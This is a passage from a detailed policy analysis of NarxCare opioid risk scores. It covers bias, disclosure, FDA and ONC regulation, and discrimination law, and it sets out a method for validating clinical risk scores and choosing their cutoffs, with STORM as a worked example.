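Oliva argues that inputs such as distance and payment would particularly hurt people of color with OUD, who are more likely to use methadone than other medications. But many methadone clinics don't report to the PDMP, so their patients' records may show no history of MOUD. The heavy weight that version 2 gives this history would then mainly affect people who collect buprenorphine from a pharmacy, whom Oliva's own sources describe as generally more affluent.

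### Women who take sedatives as well as opioids

A patient's sedative dose can raise their narcotic score by up to about 120 points, and version 1 of the ORS counts the dose twice. Studies that Oliva cites found that women with pain are more likely than men to receive psychiatric drugs and less likely to receive opioids. Women are also diagnosed more often with anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, for which doctors sometimes prescribe sedatives.

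Part of any increase in women's scores would be justified, because opioids and sedatives are dangerous together. The California preprint on measurement bias suggests that common inputs may disadvantage women, but it doesn't isolate sedatives or test NarxCare's scores. In version 2, being male raises the ORS, so a woman gets a lower score than a man of the same age with the same prescriptions. The claim that NarxCare overstates the risk of women who take both drugs is therefore still unproven.

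The Opioid Risk Tool, an older questionnaire, had a more obvious sex bias. Lynn Webster based it on published studies, one of which found that sexual abuse tripled girls' risk of addiction. He found no similar study of boys, so a history of sexual abuse raised women's scores but not men's, according to WIRED. An updated version removes the difference, but some medical-record systems apparently still use the old one.

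### The company's reply

In response to a question about how it evaluates NarxCare for bias, Bamboo Health says the analytics don't include race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method. The company doesn't report a test for bias in that answer. In 2021 it told WIRED that it made no adjustments for possible biases in the source data.

Leaving race out of a model prevents one kind of discrimination, where people with identical records get different scores because of their race. But STORM and the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also left race out, and both still made errors that differed by race. Researchers found this only because they had patients' race in other records and could compare outcomes.

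Neither Bamboo Health nor independent researchers appear to have published an audit of NarxCare that compares overdoses among patients with similar scores in different groups. The Veterans Health Administration began developing a framework for this kind of comparison in 2019, covering gender, age, race and ethnicity. PDMPs generally record a patient's name, address and date of birth, so Bamboo Health would probably have to link its scores to other records to compare patients by race.

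### Whether the scores ever used criminal or medical records

Much of the concern about bias began with the company's marketing. According to WIRED, the company said in promotional material that the model behind the ORS "may include" medical claims, health records, ambulance data and criminal-justice data. NarxCare's home page described searching medical records for diagnoses of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. A 2018 blog post suggested the company might use the distances between doctor, pharmacist and patient. Buonora and colleagues add that state user manuals still contained promises of data from outside the PDMP in May 2020.

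The company gave WIRED a different account in 2021, saying that it had designed the ORS to accept other data but that no state had chosen to add any. Bamboo Health now says that NarxCare has never contained criminal history, medical claims, sexual assault history or health-record data.

These statements can all be true if the company advertised a feature that nobody used. The published inputs for both versions of the ORS support the company's account. Oliva writes that NarxCare incorporates criminal and sexual trauma histories in several states, but her sources show that states added criminal-justice information to their PDMPs, which doesn't prove that the scores used it. The company's assurance that it uses only PDMP data doesn't rule out that use, because PDMP data in those states can include criminal records. An outsider would need to inspect the model to settle the question.

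The dispute weakens part of Oliva's case because only one of the four kinds of input she criticizes, the number of prescribers and pharmacies, appears in the company's current documentation. Her objections to that input don't depend on the others.

### When a number outweighs a patient's account

A patient with six prescribers may have a good explanation, but it helps only if the clinician believes it. Pozzi argues that opioid scores can cause what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. This happens when people can't make sense of their experience, or can't make others understand it, because the shared concepts for it are missing or don't fit. For example, before medicine recognized postpartum depression, women who had it often felt ashamed because they thought they were failing as mothers.

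Pozzi's argument has three steps. First, the software helps determine what a patient's behavior means, so visiting several doctors becomes a sign of misuse, and clinicians can't change that meaning. Second, the patient and doctor struggle to discuss the result because neither knows how the software produced it. Third, the harm falls mostly on people who already have little influence over how others interpret their lives.

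The first step is the weakest because Pozzi takes the list of inputs from Oliva, and the company denies using several of them. Clinicians can also check the prescription records and disregard the score, as one pharmacist did for a patient on buprenorphine, although fear of investigation may discourage them from doing so.

Fricker's other category, testimonial injustice, may fit better. It means giving people less credibility than they deserve, which can happen without an opaque algorithm. In a study that Oliva cites, patients with psychiatric diagnoses received opioids in 18% of their emergency visits for pain, compared with 33% for other patients. Different medical needs may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that clinicians may discount some patients' pain even without a score. A low score could help a patient whom a doctor would otherwise distrust.

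Patients who find a mistake in their records can ask the state to correct it, according to Bamboo Health. But a correction doesn't help a cancer patient whose record accurately lists six prescribers, because the score has no input for why she saw them.

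## What is disclosed, and who regulates the scores

Patients have no formal way to appeal a score. They can't open NarxCare, which is available only to users authorized by the state. Bamboo Health refers them to the state's PDMP administrator, who can give them a copy of their prescription records and correct errors in those records.

A patient could use that copy and the company's manual to calculate part of a narcotic Narx Score. The manual contains the weights and example tables for prescribers and pharmacies, but the patient would also need the state's tables for doses and overlapping days to calculate the rest. Nobody outside the company can calculate an Overdose Risk Score (ORS) from published information.

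Beverly Schechtman, the patient advocate, says in Awesome Capital's *Hidden formulas, high stakes* (2025) that patients have no way "to see, challenge, or correct errors in their score". This slightly overstates the problem, because correcting a wrong entry in the prescription record should also correct the score. But an accurate entry can still be misleading, such as a pet's prescription recorded under its owner's name, and the administrator may see nothing to correct.

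Bamboo Health advises patients who think a provider has wrongly denied them medication to talk to the provider, the PDMP administrator or the state medical board. The administrator runs a database and can't order a doctor to prescribe. The medical board can discipline doctors, but pharmacists generally answer to a separate board of pharmacy, which the company doesn't mention. Neither board is likely to act before a dependent patient goes into withdrawal.

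Patients may not learn that a score affected a decision about their care. A lender who turns someone down because of a credit report has to say so and disclose any credit score it used. Doctors and pharmacists have no comparable federal duty when they use Narx Scores. A patient may be able to get a score from a hospital that saved it in the medical record, although some states restrict the sharing of PDMP reports.

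### What the company publishes

Bamboo Health says it gives its clients comprehensive information about NarxCare, including inputs and weights. Those clients are states, health systems and pharmacy chains rather than patients, but several of the documents it gives them are online.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Narx Scores | Factors, weights, a worked example and some sample tables | Each state's full reference tables |
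| ORS formula | Inputs and approximate percentage weights | Coefficients, starting value and the conversion to three digits |
| ORS accuracy | Summary figures and deaths by score band | The cutoff behind the summary figures, and results by race or other patient group |
| ORS data | Years, region and numbers of patients | The states' names, and records that outsiders could use for testing |

Unlike a coefficient, a percentage weight cannot be used to calculate how much an input adds to a patient's score. For example, a history of medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD) has a weight of about 30% in version 2. If a patient on buprenorphine has an ORS of 480, a doctor cannot take 30% of 480 to find how much of the score comes from that history, because the percentage describes the input's importance in the model as a whole.

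With the coefficient, the doctor could work out how many points the input added to the score. A coefficient of 1.4 (an invented figure) would multiply the odds of death by about four. If risk doubles every 100 points, as the designers originally intended, that input adds about 200 points, and without it the patient would have scored about 280.

The company has a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor could easily copy a regression with ten inputs. But secrecy prevents outside testing, even by researchers who already have a state's PDMP records and death certificates.

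### From "predictive" to "does not predict"

The company used to market the ORS as a prediction. Appriss Health's *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019), which the District of Columbia's health department hosts, lists it among the "Predictive Risk Scores" for outcomes including overdose and addiction. The tutorial *Overdose Risk Score*, on the Texas PDMP's website, says the score represents "the risk of unintentional overdose death".

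Bamboo Health's *Product Overview NarxCare* (2022) still used the heading "Predictive Risk Scores". *PMP Report Explained*, a help page from another software vendor, iCoreConnect, also describes the ORS as "a predictive score for unintentional overdose death".

In its 2023 overview, Bamboo Health still called the ORS an indicator of the likelihood of overdose death, but in a fact sheet dated September 2023, it wrote only of a "correlation" with overdose risk.

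Bamboo Health now states that the ORS "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose. When asked whether the score works like a credit score, with higher scores meaning higher risk, the company says no, because credit scores are predictive tools. That is hard to reconcile with *About NarxCare*, the patient leaflet on the Florida health department's website, which says a lower ORS is generally associated with a lower risk of overdose.

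The new wording is true in a narrow sense, but it is true of every risk score. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has made a prediction, even without saying whether it will rain.

The wording matters because US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, and a company's own claims are important evidence of that use. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, took the position that the exemption for decision support did not cover software that produces a risk score for a specific condition. A company that advertised a predictive score for overdose death was describing almost exactly this kind of software.

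FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says exempt software must not provide "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Bamboo Health's current wording closely follows this, stating that the ORS "does not provide specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment directives". But it omits "output", and a score is an output even if it isn't a directive.

The fact sheet's milder wording appeared about four months after critics asked FDA to take NarxCare off the market. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that lawyers influenced the change. The company also had a good scientific reason to claim less, because version 1 performed poorly in a second state.

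### The four conditions for exemption

In December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, according to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026), a law firm's summary. One of them is decision support for health professionals, provided that it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
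2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Bamboo Health said in Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) that NarxCare is "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers make decisions. This argument is awkward because the third condition for exemption requires software to support or provide recommendations. The company's annual report for 2021, excerpted in Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk*, called the product "a clinical decision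 support tool".

Separate exemptions cover software that keeps patient records or displays data. They might cover NarxCare's charts and its list of prescriptions, but a score goes beyond display because the software has to calculate it. FDA can judge the parts of a product separately, so the list could be exempt even if the ORS were a device.

**Images and signals.** NarxCare meets the first condition because two years of prescriptions are not a "pattern" as FDA uses the word. FDA means repeated measurements of a signal, such as readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

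**Medical information.** NarxCare probably also meets the second condition, because doctors and patients routinely discuss which drugs a patient has received. FDA also expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the information's relevance to care. The company can cite published studies that link overdose to the number of pharmacies a patient has used if a critic argues that this number has little to do with care.

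The company told Axios that four states had requested information beyond pharmacy records, such as a patient's overdose history or whether the patient had died. That is also medical information. Using criminal records would be much harder to defend under this condition, but the company denies that NarxCare has ever analyzed them.

**Recommendations.** FDA has changed its position most on the third condition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that FDA's 2022 guidance treated a "risk score for a specific disease or condition" as a specific output that failed this condition. The ORS would have had difficulty passing. The case for the Narx Scores was stronger, because their formula summarizes exposure to drugs and doesn't estimate the risk of any condition, though the company's older marketing equated them with risk.

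In January 2026, FDA deleted that sentence. It still holds that software fails if it gives a specific output, but it now uses "enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. That is, FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules, although they may still apply. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA can withdraw this discretion later.

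FDA's examples include software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another example is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. FDA would still regulate the cardiovascular software if it predicted events in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data with no established relevance.

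The ORS resembles FDA's cardiovascular example, since both use ordinary clinical information to indicate the risk of a serious event. But in both cases a doctor has several reasonable ways to respond to a high risk, so it's unclear whether "only one option is clinically appropriate".

Bamboo Health's more specific advice could help its case with FDA, which accepts software that gives clinicians a list of options. In its 2023 fact sheet, the company listed monitoring, a dose taper and naloxone as possible responses to risk. That list is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it makes no recommendations.

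The discretion applies only to software that meets the other conditions, so the fourth condition, independent review, is very important. FDA recommends that developers explain several things in plain language, even if the software is proprietary.

| FDA's recommendation | What Bamboo Health provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | A stated purpose and users, and a warning against time-critical use of the ORS | No stated outcome that the score should improve |
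| Inputs | A full list in the manual | The list beside the score omits two of the larger inputs |
| Method and data | The type of model, number of deaths, years and region | No state names and little about the patients' characteristics |
| Validation results | Summary accuracy and a test in a second state | No cutoff, no results by patient group, and a PPV that assumes half the patients died |
| Missing information | A help page explaining that 000 can mean missing data | The same 000 also appears for patients with no exposure |

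The company can reasonably argue that this is enough. FDA's examples of software that fails the fourth condition include a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program's developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the differences between the development and validation data, or the variables behind each recommendation. Bamboo Health discloses at least some information about all three.

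The FDA doesn't ask for coefficients either. In 2026 it relaxed the standard, asking for a summary of the method "at a level of detail appropriate for the intended user". Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with proprietary technology to welcome the change.

The main argument against the company is based on the validation results. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge how the software might perform on their own patients, and the company's inflated positive predictive values make that harder.

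The way clinicians use the score is another problem. FDA doesn't accept software intended for urgent decisions under the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and are more prone to automation bias. Bamboo Health warns against time-critical use, which helps its case because the legal test is what the maker intends. But the company also encourages clinicians to look at the scores early in a visit, and some of those visits are to emergency departments.

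The Narx Scores therefore have a fairly good claim to exemption, because a clinician can follow the arithmetic. The ORS has a weaker claim, because clinicians can find out what goes into it but get a poor idea of how well it works from the published figures.

### Two petitions to FDA

FDA has never publicly decided whether NarxCare is a medical device. In 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit that works to prevent substance use disorder, petitioned FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, which broadly means one whose labeling or registration breaks the rules. The petition, from Lynn Webster and Michael Barnes, also asked for a warning letter and a mandatory recall.

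Webster argued that doctors need enough information about a score to override it. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, told Axios that Bamboo Health was "splitting hairs" in claiming an exemption. But Ben Zegarelli, a medical device lawyer, warned that regulating NarxCare could bring FDA into conflict with state laws. FDA might instead decide that the states should regulate the software because it helps run their PDMPs.

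That conflict looks avoidable if the FDA acts only on the scores. States could keep the databases that doctors must check, as states without NarxCare already do.

*CDRH Petitions*, a list from FDA's device center, shows that the agency received the petition on May 1, 2023 and answered on July 21. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that FDA rejected it as "not within the scope" of the petition process. FDA probably did so because the petition asked for action against a particular company, which the agency treats as an enforcement decision. The rejection therefore doesn't support either side's view of what NarxCare is.

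Schechtman's group, the Doctor Patient Forum, filed a second petition on March 11, 2025, asking FDA to classify and regulate NarxCare as medical device software and to make companies disclose their algorithms. Because this petition asks FDA to classify a product, it should be harder to reject on the same procedural ground. FDA's list still showed no response in April 2026.

Others pushed FDA in the opposite direction. In February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw the 2022 guidance and propose a version that followed the statute. That July, Barbara Evans argued in another petition that the guidance violated the First Amendment by regulating physicians' professional speech. FDA answered both on January 17, 2025, but the guidance remained in place for almost another year.

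FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026 without asking for public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA issued a version with a minor correction on January 29.

The 2022 guidance also appears to have listed software that flags possible opioid addiction as an example of a device, which would have been the closest match to NarxCare. None of the 32 device examples in the 2026 guidance predicts opioid addiction or overdose. Some papers published in 2026 still cite the deleted sentence about risk scores as if it were FDA's current policy.

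Neither version is binding, and the statute hasn't changed. It also lets the government return exempt decision-support software to device rules if it finds, after public comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government doesn't appear to have used this power against NarxCare. FDA Law Blog reports that the agency plans a new draft of its wider policy on device software, so further changes are possible.

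Whether NarxCare is a device affects what regulators learn about harm. According to Hall Render, nobody has to report adverse events involving non-device software. If a pharmacist refuses buprenorphine because of a score and the patient dies, FDA may never hear about it. FDA concluded in 2024 that the available information on such software generally showed more benefits than risks, but acknowledged that adverse events might be underrepresented. The agency took comments for an updated report until August 13, 2026.

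### Transparency rules for medical-record software

A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies medical-record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they offer, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They have also had to manage the tools' risks.

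According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the required information includes who developed and paid for the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses certain demographic data. Users must be able to find a plain-language description through the software.

The rule applies more clearly to Epic's opioid risk score than to NarxCare. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule covers predictive tools supplied as part of certified software. Epic builds its score into its own product. NarxCare comes from another company through a connection to the state's PDMP, so the developer of the medical-record software could argue that it doesn't supply NarxCare.

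ONC also decided not to require software to show when another company's source attributes are unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A doctor might therefore see a NarxCare score in a certified medical record without this information or any notice that it is missing.

Even this limited requirement is about to end. On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that drops both the source attributes and the risk-management duty for predictive tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

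ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that fewer requirements will reduce developers' costs and increase competition, giving providers more choice. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 2026, and some provisions follow on January 1, 2027.

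The loss for opioid scores is modest. The old rule required developers to describe a tool's performance but didn't require the tool to meet any particular standard, so a hospital could read about a weak score and still use it. If developers stop publishing this information, though, hospitals will have less basis for rejecting a weak score.

### Discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and pharmacies. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a provider uses to support clinical decisions.

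This rule depends on how the hospital or pharmacy uses a product, whereas FDA's exemption depends largely on what the product's maker intends. If a doctor consults the ORS before prescribing, it doesn't matter under this rule whether Bamboo Health calls the score predictive.

Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Version 2 of the ORS uses age and gender, so a hospital that switched to it should have considered whether those inputs lead its doctors to treat patients unfairly.

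Using age or gender isn't automatically discriminatory, since overdose rates differ by both. The heavy weight on MOUD history may be a greater legal risk. Federal disability law can protect people in treatment for addiction, so a patient refused care because that history raised the score might have a claim. Race isn't an input, so it wouldn't trigger the duty to identify tools that use such traits as inputs, but a provider still can't use a score in a way that discriminates by race.

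The hospital or pharmacy has to comply with the rule, although Bamboo Health has most of the information needed to check the score. The rule requires only reasonable efforts, so a provider might comply by asking the company about bias, even if it receives no test results.

A federal court struck down the regulation's protections for gender identity in 2025, but the ruling didn't concern the provisions on decision tools, which appear to remain in force. There is no sign of a public enforcement case over NarxCare.

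### What states can demand

States have the most direct control over the scores. They decide whether to turn NarxCare on, who can see PDMP data and what other records to add. They can also turn the scores off and keep the prescription database, without waiting for the FDA to decide whether the software is a medical device.

State PDMP laws mainly govern which prescriptions pharmacies report, who must check the database and who may see it. Legislators wrote many of these laws to cover lists of prescriptions, not scores. A law that requires doctors to consult the PDMP doesn't usually address whether anyone has tested the score shown beside the records. No state is known to require an independent test of NarxCare before clinicians use it.

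A state could ask for one in its contract. It could also require the company to disclose the coefficients and cutoffs, report accuracy for different groups of patients, and announce changes to the model before they take effect. The company might refuse or charge more, and a small state has limited bargaining power with a vendor that supplies most of the country's PDMPs.

A state that buys NarxCare separately, as Iowa does, can decide whether to keep it each time the contract comes up for renewal.

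## How to specify and test a score before it affects care

A hospital or state can settle most of the important questions about an opioid risk score before any doctor sees it. The order matters, because later decisions depend on earlier ones:

1. Name the action that a high score will trigger.
2. Choose a target that bears on that action.
3. Count the harms of withholding care.
4. Test the score on recent local patients at the true base rate.
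5. Report the results for each group of patients.
6. Fix the cutoff.
7. Run the score unseen.
8. Test its effect on patients in a trial.
9. Monitor it for drift, the loss of accuracy as drugs, patients and prescribing change.
10. Give patients a way to contest it.

### The action and the target

McElfresh and colleagues would begin by asking which decisions a tool should influence and what effect it should have on patients and clinicians. FDA guidance that they cite calls the written answer a "definition statement". "Raising awareness" is too vague an answer, because a doctor who notices a high score still has to decide what to do about it. Each possible response needs its own target and has its own cost when the score is wrong:

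| Response to a high score | Suitable target | Main cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Offer naloxone | Any opioid overdose, including from illicit drugs | An unused kit, some stigma |
| Review the patient's care as a team | Serious events that a review might prevent | Staff time |
| Reassess a new prescription after a month | Long-term use that nobody intended | An extra appointment |
| Refuse or taper an opioid | The difference in total harm with and without the drug | Pain, withdrawal, suicide, illicit opioids |

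For refusing or tapering an opioid, the target is the difference Δ defined earlier, which no database contains.

### The harm of withholding care

Estimates of that harm are observational, but they are too large for developers to leave out. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* followed people in British Columbia on long-term opioids for pain. Among those with no diagnosis of opioid use disorder (OUD), stopping the drug was associated with a 44% higher risk of overdose (95% confidence interval, 12% to 83%). Among those with OUD who had not received treatment such as methadone, stopping was associated with about three times the risk.

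The evidence on tapering is mixed. In the same study, tapering was associated with a lower risk of overdose among people with untreated OUD. But Physician's Weekly describes a study of more than 100,000 American patients on stable, fairly high doses, who had 9.3 overdose events per 100 person-years after a taper, compared with 5.5 in periods without one. According to the National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025), an expert committee found it unclear whether tapering was safer than keeping the dose the same.

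Developers can't assume that less opioid means less harm. They could use a range of estimates and check whether the score would still help patients under the most pessimistic one.

### Recent local patients

A score that ranks patients well in one place can give badly wrong probabilities in another. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model* tested a Swedish tool for predicting suicide after self-harm on 16,130 patients at an English hospital. The tool ranked patients fairly well, with a c-statistic of 0.73, but 106 people died by suicide within a year, 56% of the number it predicted. The researchers then recalibrated it by adjusting its probabilities to match the local death rate.

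A similar adjustment worked for a model built on PDMP records. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model*, published in September 2026, applied a logistic regression from California to Kentucky patients who had received no opioids for two years before a new prescription. The model predicts which of them will become long-term users, defined as patients who fill at least three prescriptions over more than 90 days without a long gap.

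The researchers tested the model on 314,105 patients who started an opioid in 2023, of whom 8,980 (2.9%) became long-term users. Its AUC was 0.919, compared with 0.930 for the best of five machine-learning models built specifically for Kentucky. Its predicted probabilities closely matched the actual rates, but this match is slightly overstated because, as the researchers acknowledge, they adjusted the model on the same patients they used to test it.

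Most of the score's warnings are still false alarms. Its published positive predictive value is 18%, and its published sensitivity and specificity imply about 16% at the 2023 base rate. Among patients below the cutoff, 99.3% did not become long-term users, but the figure for all patients was already 97.1%.

The model also uses information from the first 30 days of treatment, including dose changes, so it can't guide the first prescription. Some of its accuracy must come from data on who is still filling prescriptions a month later. The researchers suggest reassessing the patient at that point so that long-term use doesn't begin by default. This is a suitable response, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps.

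Its main advantage over the ORS is that its code is public, so a state can inspect and change it. Building the original took a team more than a year, but the researchers adapted it to Kentucky in a week. A state agency with prepared data could do the same without buying a secret formula.

### Results for each group, and the standards for reporting them

A single accuracy figure can hide differences between groups of patients. *OverdoseMoE* (2026) used veterans' records to test several versions of an AI model that predicts opioid overdose within 180 days. The best AUC from any version was about 0.72 for patients in their sixties but 0.63 for those aged 71 to 80. The best PPV was 13.5% for men and 11.5% for women. A hospital with many older patients would want to see the results by age before buying the model.

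Small groups are harder to assess. If 50 people in a group overdosed and a score flagged 25 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. The Veterans Health Administration had this problem when it checked STORM on about 4.2 million patients' records, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. Error rates differed by race and ethnicity, but the results for Native American and Asian veterans were hard to interpret. A developer can combine several years of data or report the uncertainty, but shouldn't assume a score is fair to a group when there is too little evidence to tell.

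*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers should report about a clinical prediction model. It covers both ordinary regression and machine learning, so it applies to the ORS.

A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, helps reviewers judge whether a model's results are likely to be biased. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool, describes 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* adds that this new version of the tool includes criteria on algorithmic bias and on how well the data represent patients.

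A reviewer can also answer "no information", and would have to if asked how the company chose the cutoff behind the ORS's accuracy figures. Even a model that passes every question could make patients worse off, because both standards cover the quality of predictions and not what doctors do with them.

### How the action decides the cutoff

Suppose a patient has a probability p of an overdose. Acting on a flag brings a benefit B if the patient would have overdosed and a harm H if not. On average, acting is worthwhile when

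p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p / (1 − p) > H / B. The ratio H / B is the harm of a false flag relative to the benefit of a true one, written here as w. The cutoff should be the probability at which the two sides are equal, w / (1 + w).

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so w is 1/4.

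The same ratio gives a way to score a whole policy, called net benefit:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × w

where n is the number of patients. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. A score is worth using only if it beats both doing nothing and acting on everyone, as *Decision curve analysis* explains. Because people disagree about w, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend comparing the options across a range of preferences.

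In *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, Epic's score produced 185 true flags and 2,480 false ones. Its net benefit is positive only if w, the harm of acting on a false flag divided by the benefit of acting on a true one, is below about 1/13 (185/2,480). Above that threshold, acting on the flags would leave patients worse off overall than using no score.

The next table compares Epic's cutoff with lower ones, using the bell-curve estimates from the earlier discussion of accuracy. The last two columns show net benefit multiplied by n, in units of one true flag. The values of w are invented.

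| Policy | True flags | False flags | Offering naloxone, w = 1/200 | Refusing a prescription, w = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epic's cutoff | 185 | 2,480 | 173 | −91 |
| 95% specificity | 827 | 35,120 | 651 | −3,075 |
| 90% specificity | 1,157 | 70,240 | 806 | −6,647 |
| 80% specificity | 1,583 | 140,480 | 881 | −14,026 |
| Flag everyone | 2,362 | 702,402 | −1,150 | −75,683 |

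For naloxone, w = 1/200 means accepting 200 unneeded kits to get one to a patient who will have an event. At that weight, Epic's cutoff is much too high, and flagging about a fifth of patients would achieve five times as much. Epic's target includes new diagnoses of OUD as well as overdoses, so some correctly flagged patients would gain little from naloxone. If that halved the average benefit, w would be 1/100 and the 95% row would come out best, well ahead of Epic's cutoff. If kits were so cheap and harmless that w was 1/1,000, offering them to everyone would beat every row in the table.

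Suppose that refusing a prescription prevents one event in five and does every refused patient 2% as much harm as an event. A correctly flagged patient then gains 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 on average and a wrongly flagged one loses 0.02, so w is 0.02/0.18 = 1/9. Under these assumptions, Epic's cutoff does more harm than good, while a far stricter one that flags about 290 patients instead of 2,665 does slightly more good than harm. If refusal did half as much harm, Epic's cutoff would also do slightly more good than harm, so the result depends heavily on how carefully that harm is counted.

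This calculation also assumes that refusal prevents overdoses. The British Columbia figures suggest that refusal may cause overdoses in patients who are dependent on opioids. If it does, B is negative for those patients, and refusing them is not worthwhile at any cutoff.

Developers often choose a cutoff without considering what action a flag will lead to. The Kentucky study used a common method, maximizing the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is equivalent to setting w by the base rate. The study's cutoff of 3% implies that one true flag is worth about 32 false ones. That may be reasonable if a flag leads to an extra appointment, but the researchers call the cutoff exploratory, and a clinic would need to choose its own.

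### Running the score unseen, then in a trial

In a silent run, the software calculates real patients' scores in the live record system, but no clinician sees them. The hospital can find missing data, count how many patients would trigger an alert each week and compare the predictions with what happens. It has to make this comparison before doctors see the scores, because their responses change the outcomes. If naloxone and closer follow-up prevent overdoses among high-scoring patients, the score will look less accurate because the overdoses it predicted didn't happen.

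UPMC, a large health system based in Pennsylvania, has followed this order. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a model that estimates each primary care patient's overdose risk over the next three months. Researchers checked its fairness and calibration during development and again in a four-month silent run. They then planned a trial that randomly assigns practices to three groups with different combinations of risk information and alerts.

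Some of the alerts prompt doctors to justify their decisions. That could make doctors more careful or make it easier to refuse treatment, so a trial of this kind should also count patients who lose pain treatment. UPMC's cutoff flags patients whose risk would put them in roughly the top 7.5% of the training data. A percentile cutoff keeps the workload manageable but doesn't show whether the alert does more good than harm at that level of risk.

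### The STORM trial

The Veterans Health Administration has gone furthest in testing a score together with the action it triggers. Its STORM tool estimates a patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. The inputs include mental health and substance use diagnoses, other illnesses, past overdoses, emergency visits and opioid dose, according to *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), a profile by the federal health-research agency AHRQ. STORM shows clinicians the patient's risk factors and suggests responses such as naloxone, a suicide safety plan, medication for opioid use disorder or non-drug pain treatment.

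*Development and applications of the Veterans Health Administration's Stratification Tool* (2017) describes a model fitted to 1,135,601 veterans who received opioids in the 2010 fiscal year, 2.1% of whom had an event in the following year. The paper reports an AUC above 0.80. The 100,000 patients with the highest scores included 50.2% of those who had an event, but about 88% of the 100,000 would be false alarms. The model would flag 7.9% of all patients without an event, which AHRQ misstates as incorrectly identifying "only 7.9%" of the high-risk group.

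In March 2018 the agency required its medical centers to review the care of every patient in the top 1% of scores. Each review team had to include a facility lead and someone from addiction or mental health care who could get a patient into treatment quickly. Specialists in pain, pharmacy or suicide prevention could join when needed. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, half of the centers, chosen at random, were also told to expect extra oversight if they completed too few reviews.

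The trial tested the effect of expanding the mandate from the top 1% of patients to the top 5%. The agency randomly chose which of its 140 centers would expand first, about eleven months after the notice, and the others followed six months later. Researchers compared patients ranked between the top 1% and the top 5% before and after their center expanded. This stepped-wedge design let the agency give every center the program and still learn from the random order in which they expanded.

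The two cutoffs, which corresponded to predicted risks of 16.6% and 6.1%, also imply values of w. The expansion made sense only if the benefit of one useful review outweighed the harm of about 15 unnecessary ones, compared with five at the original cutoff.

### What the mandate did to deaths and prescriptions

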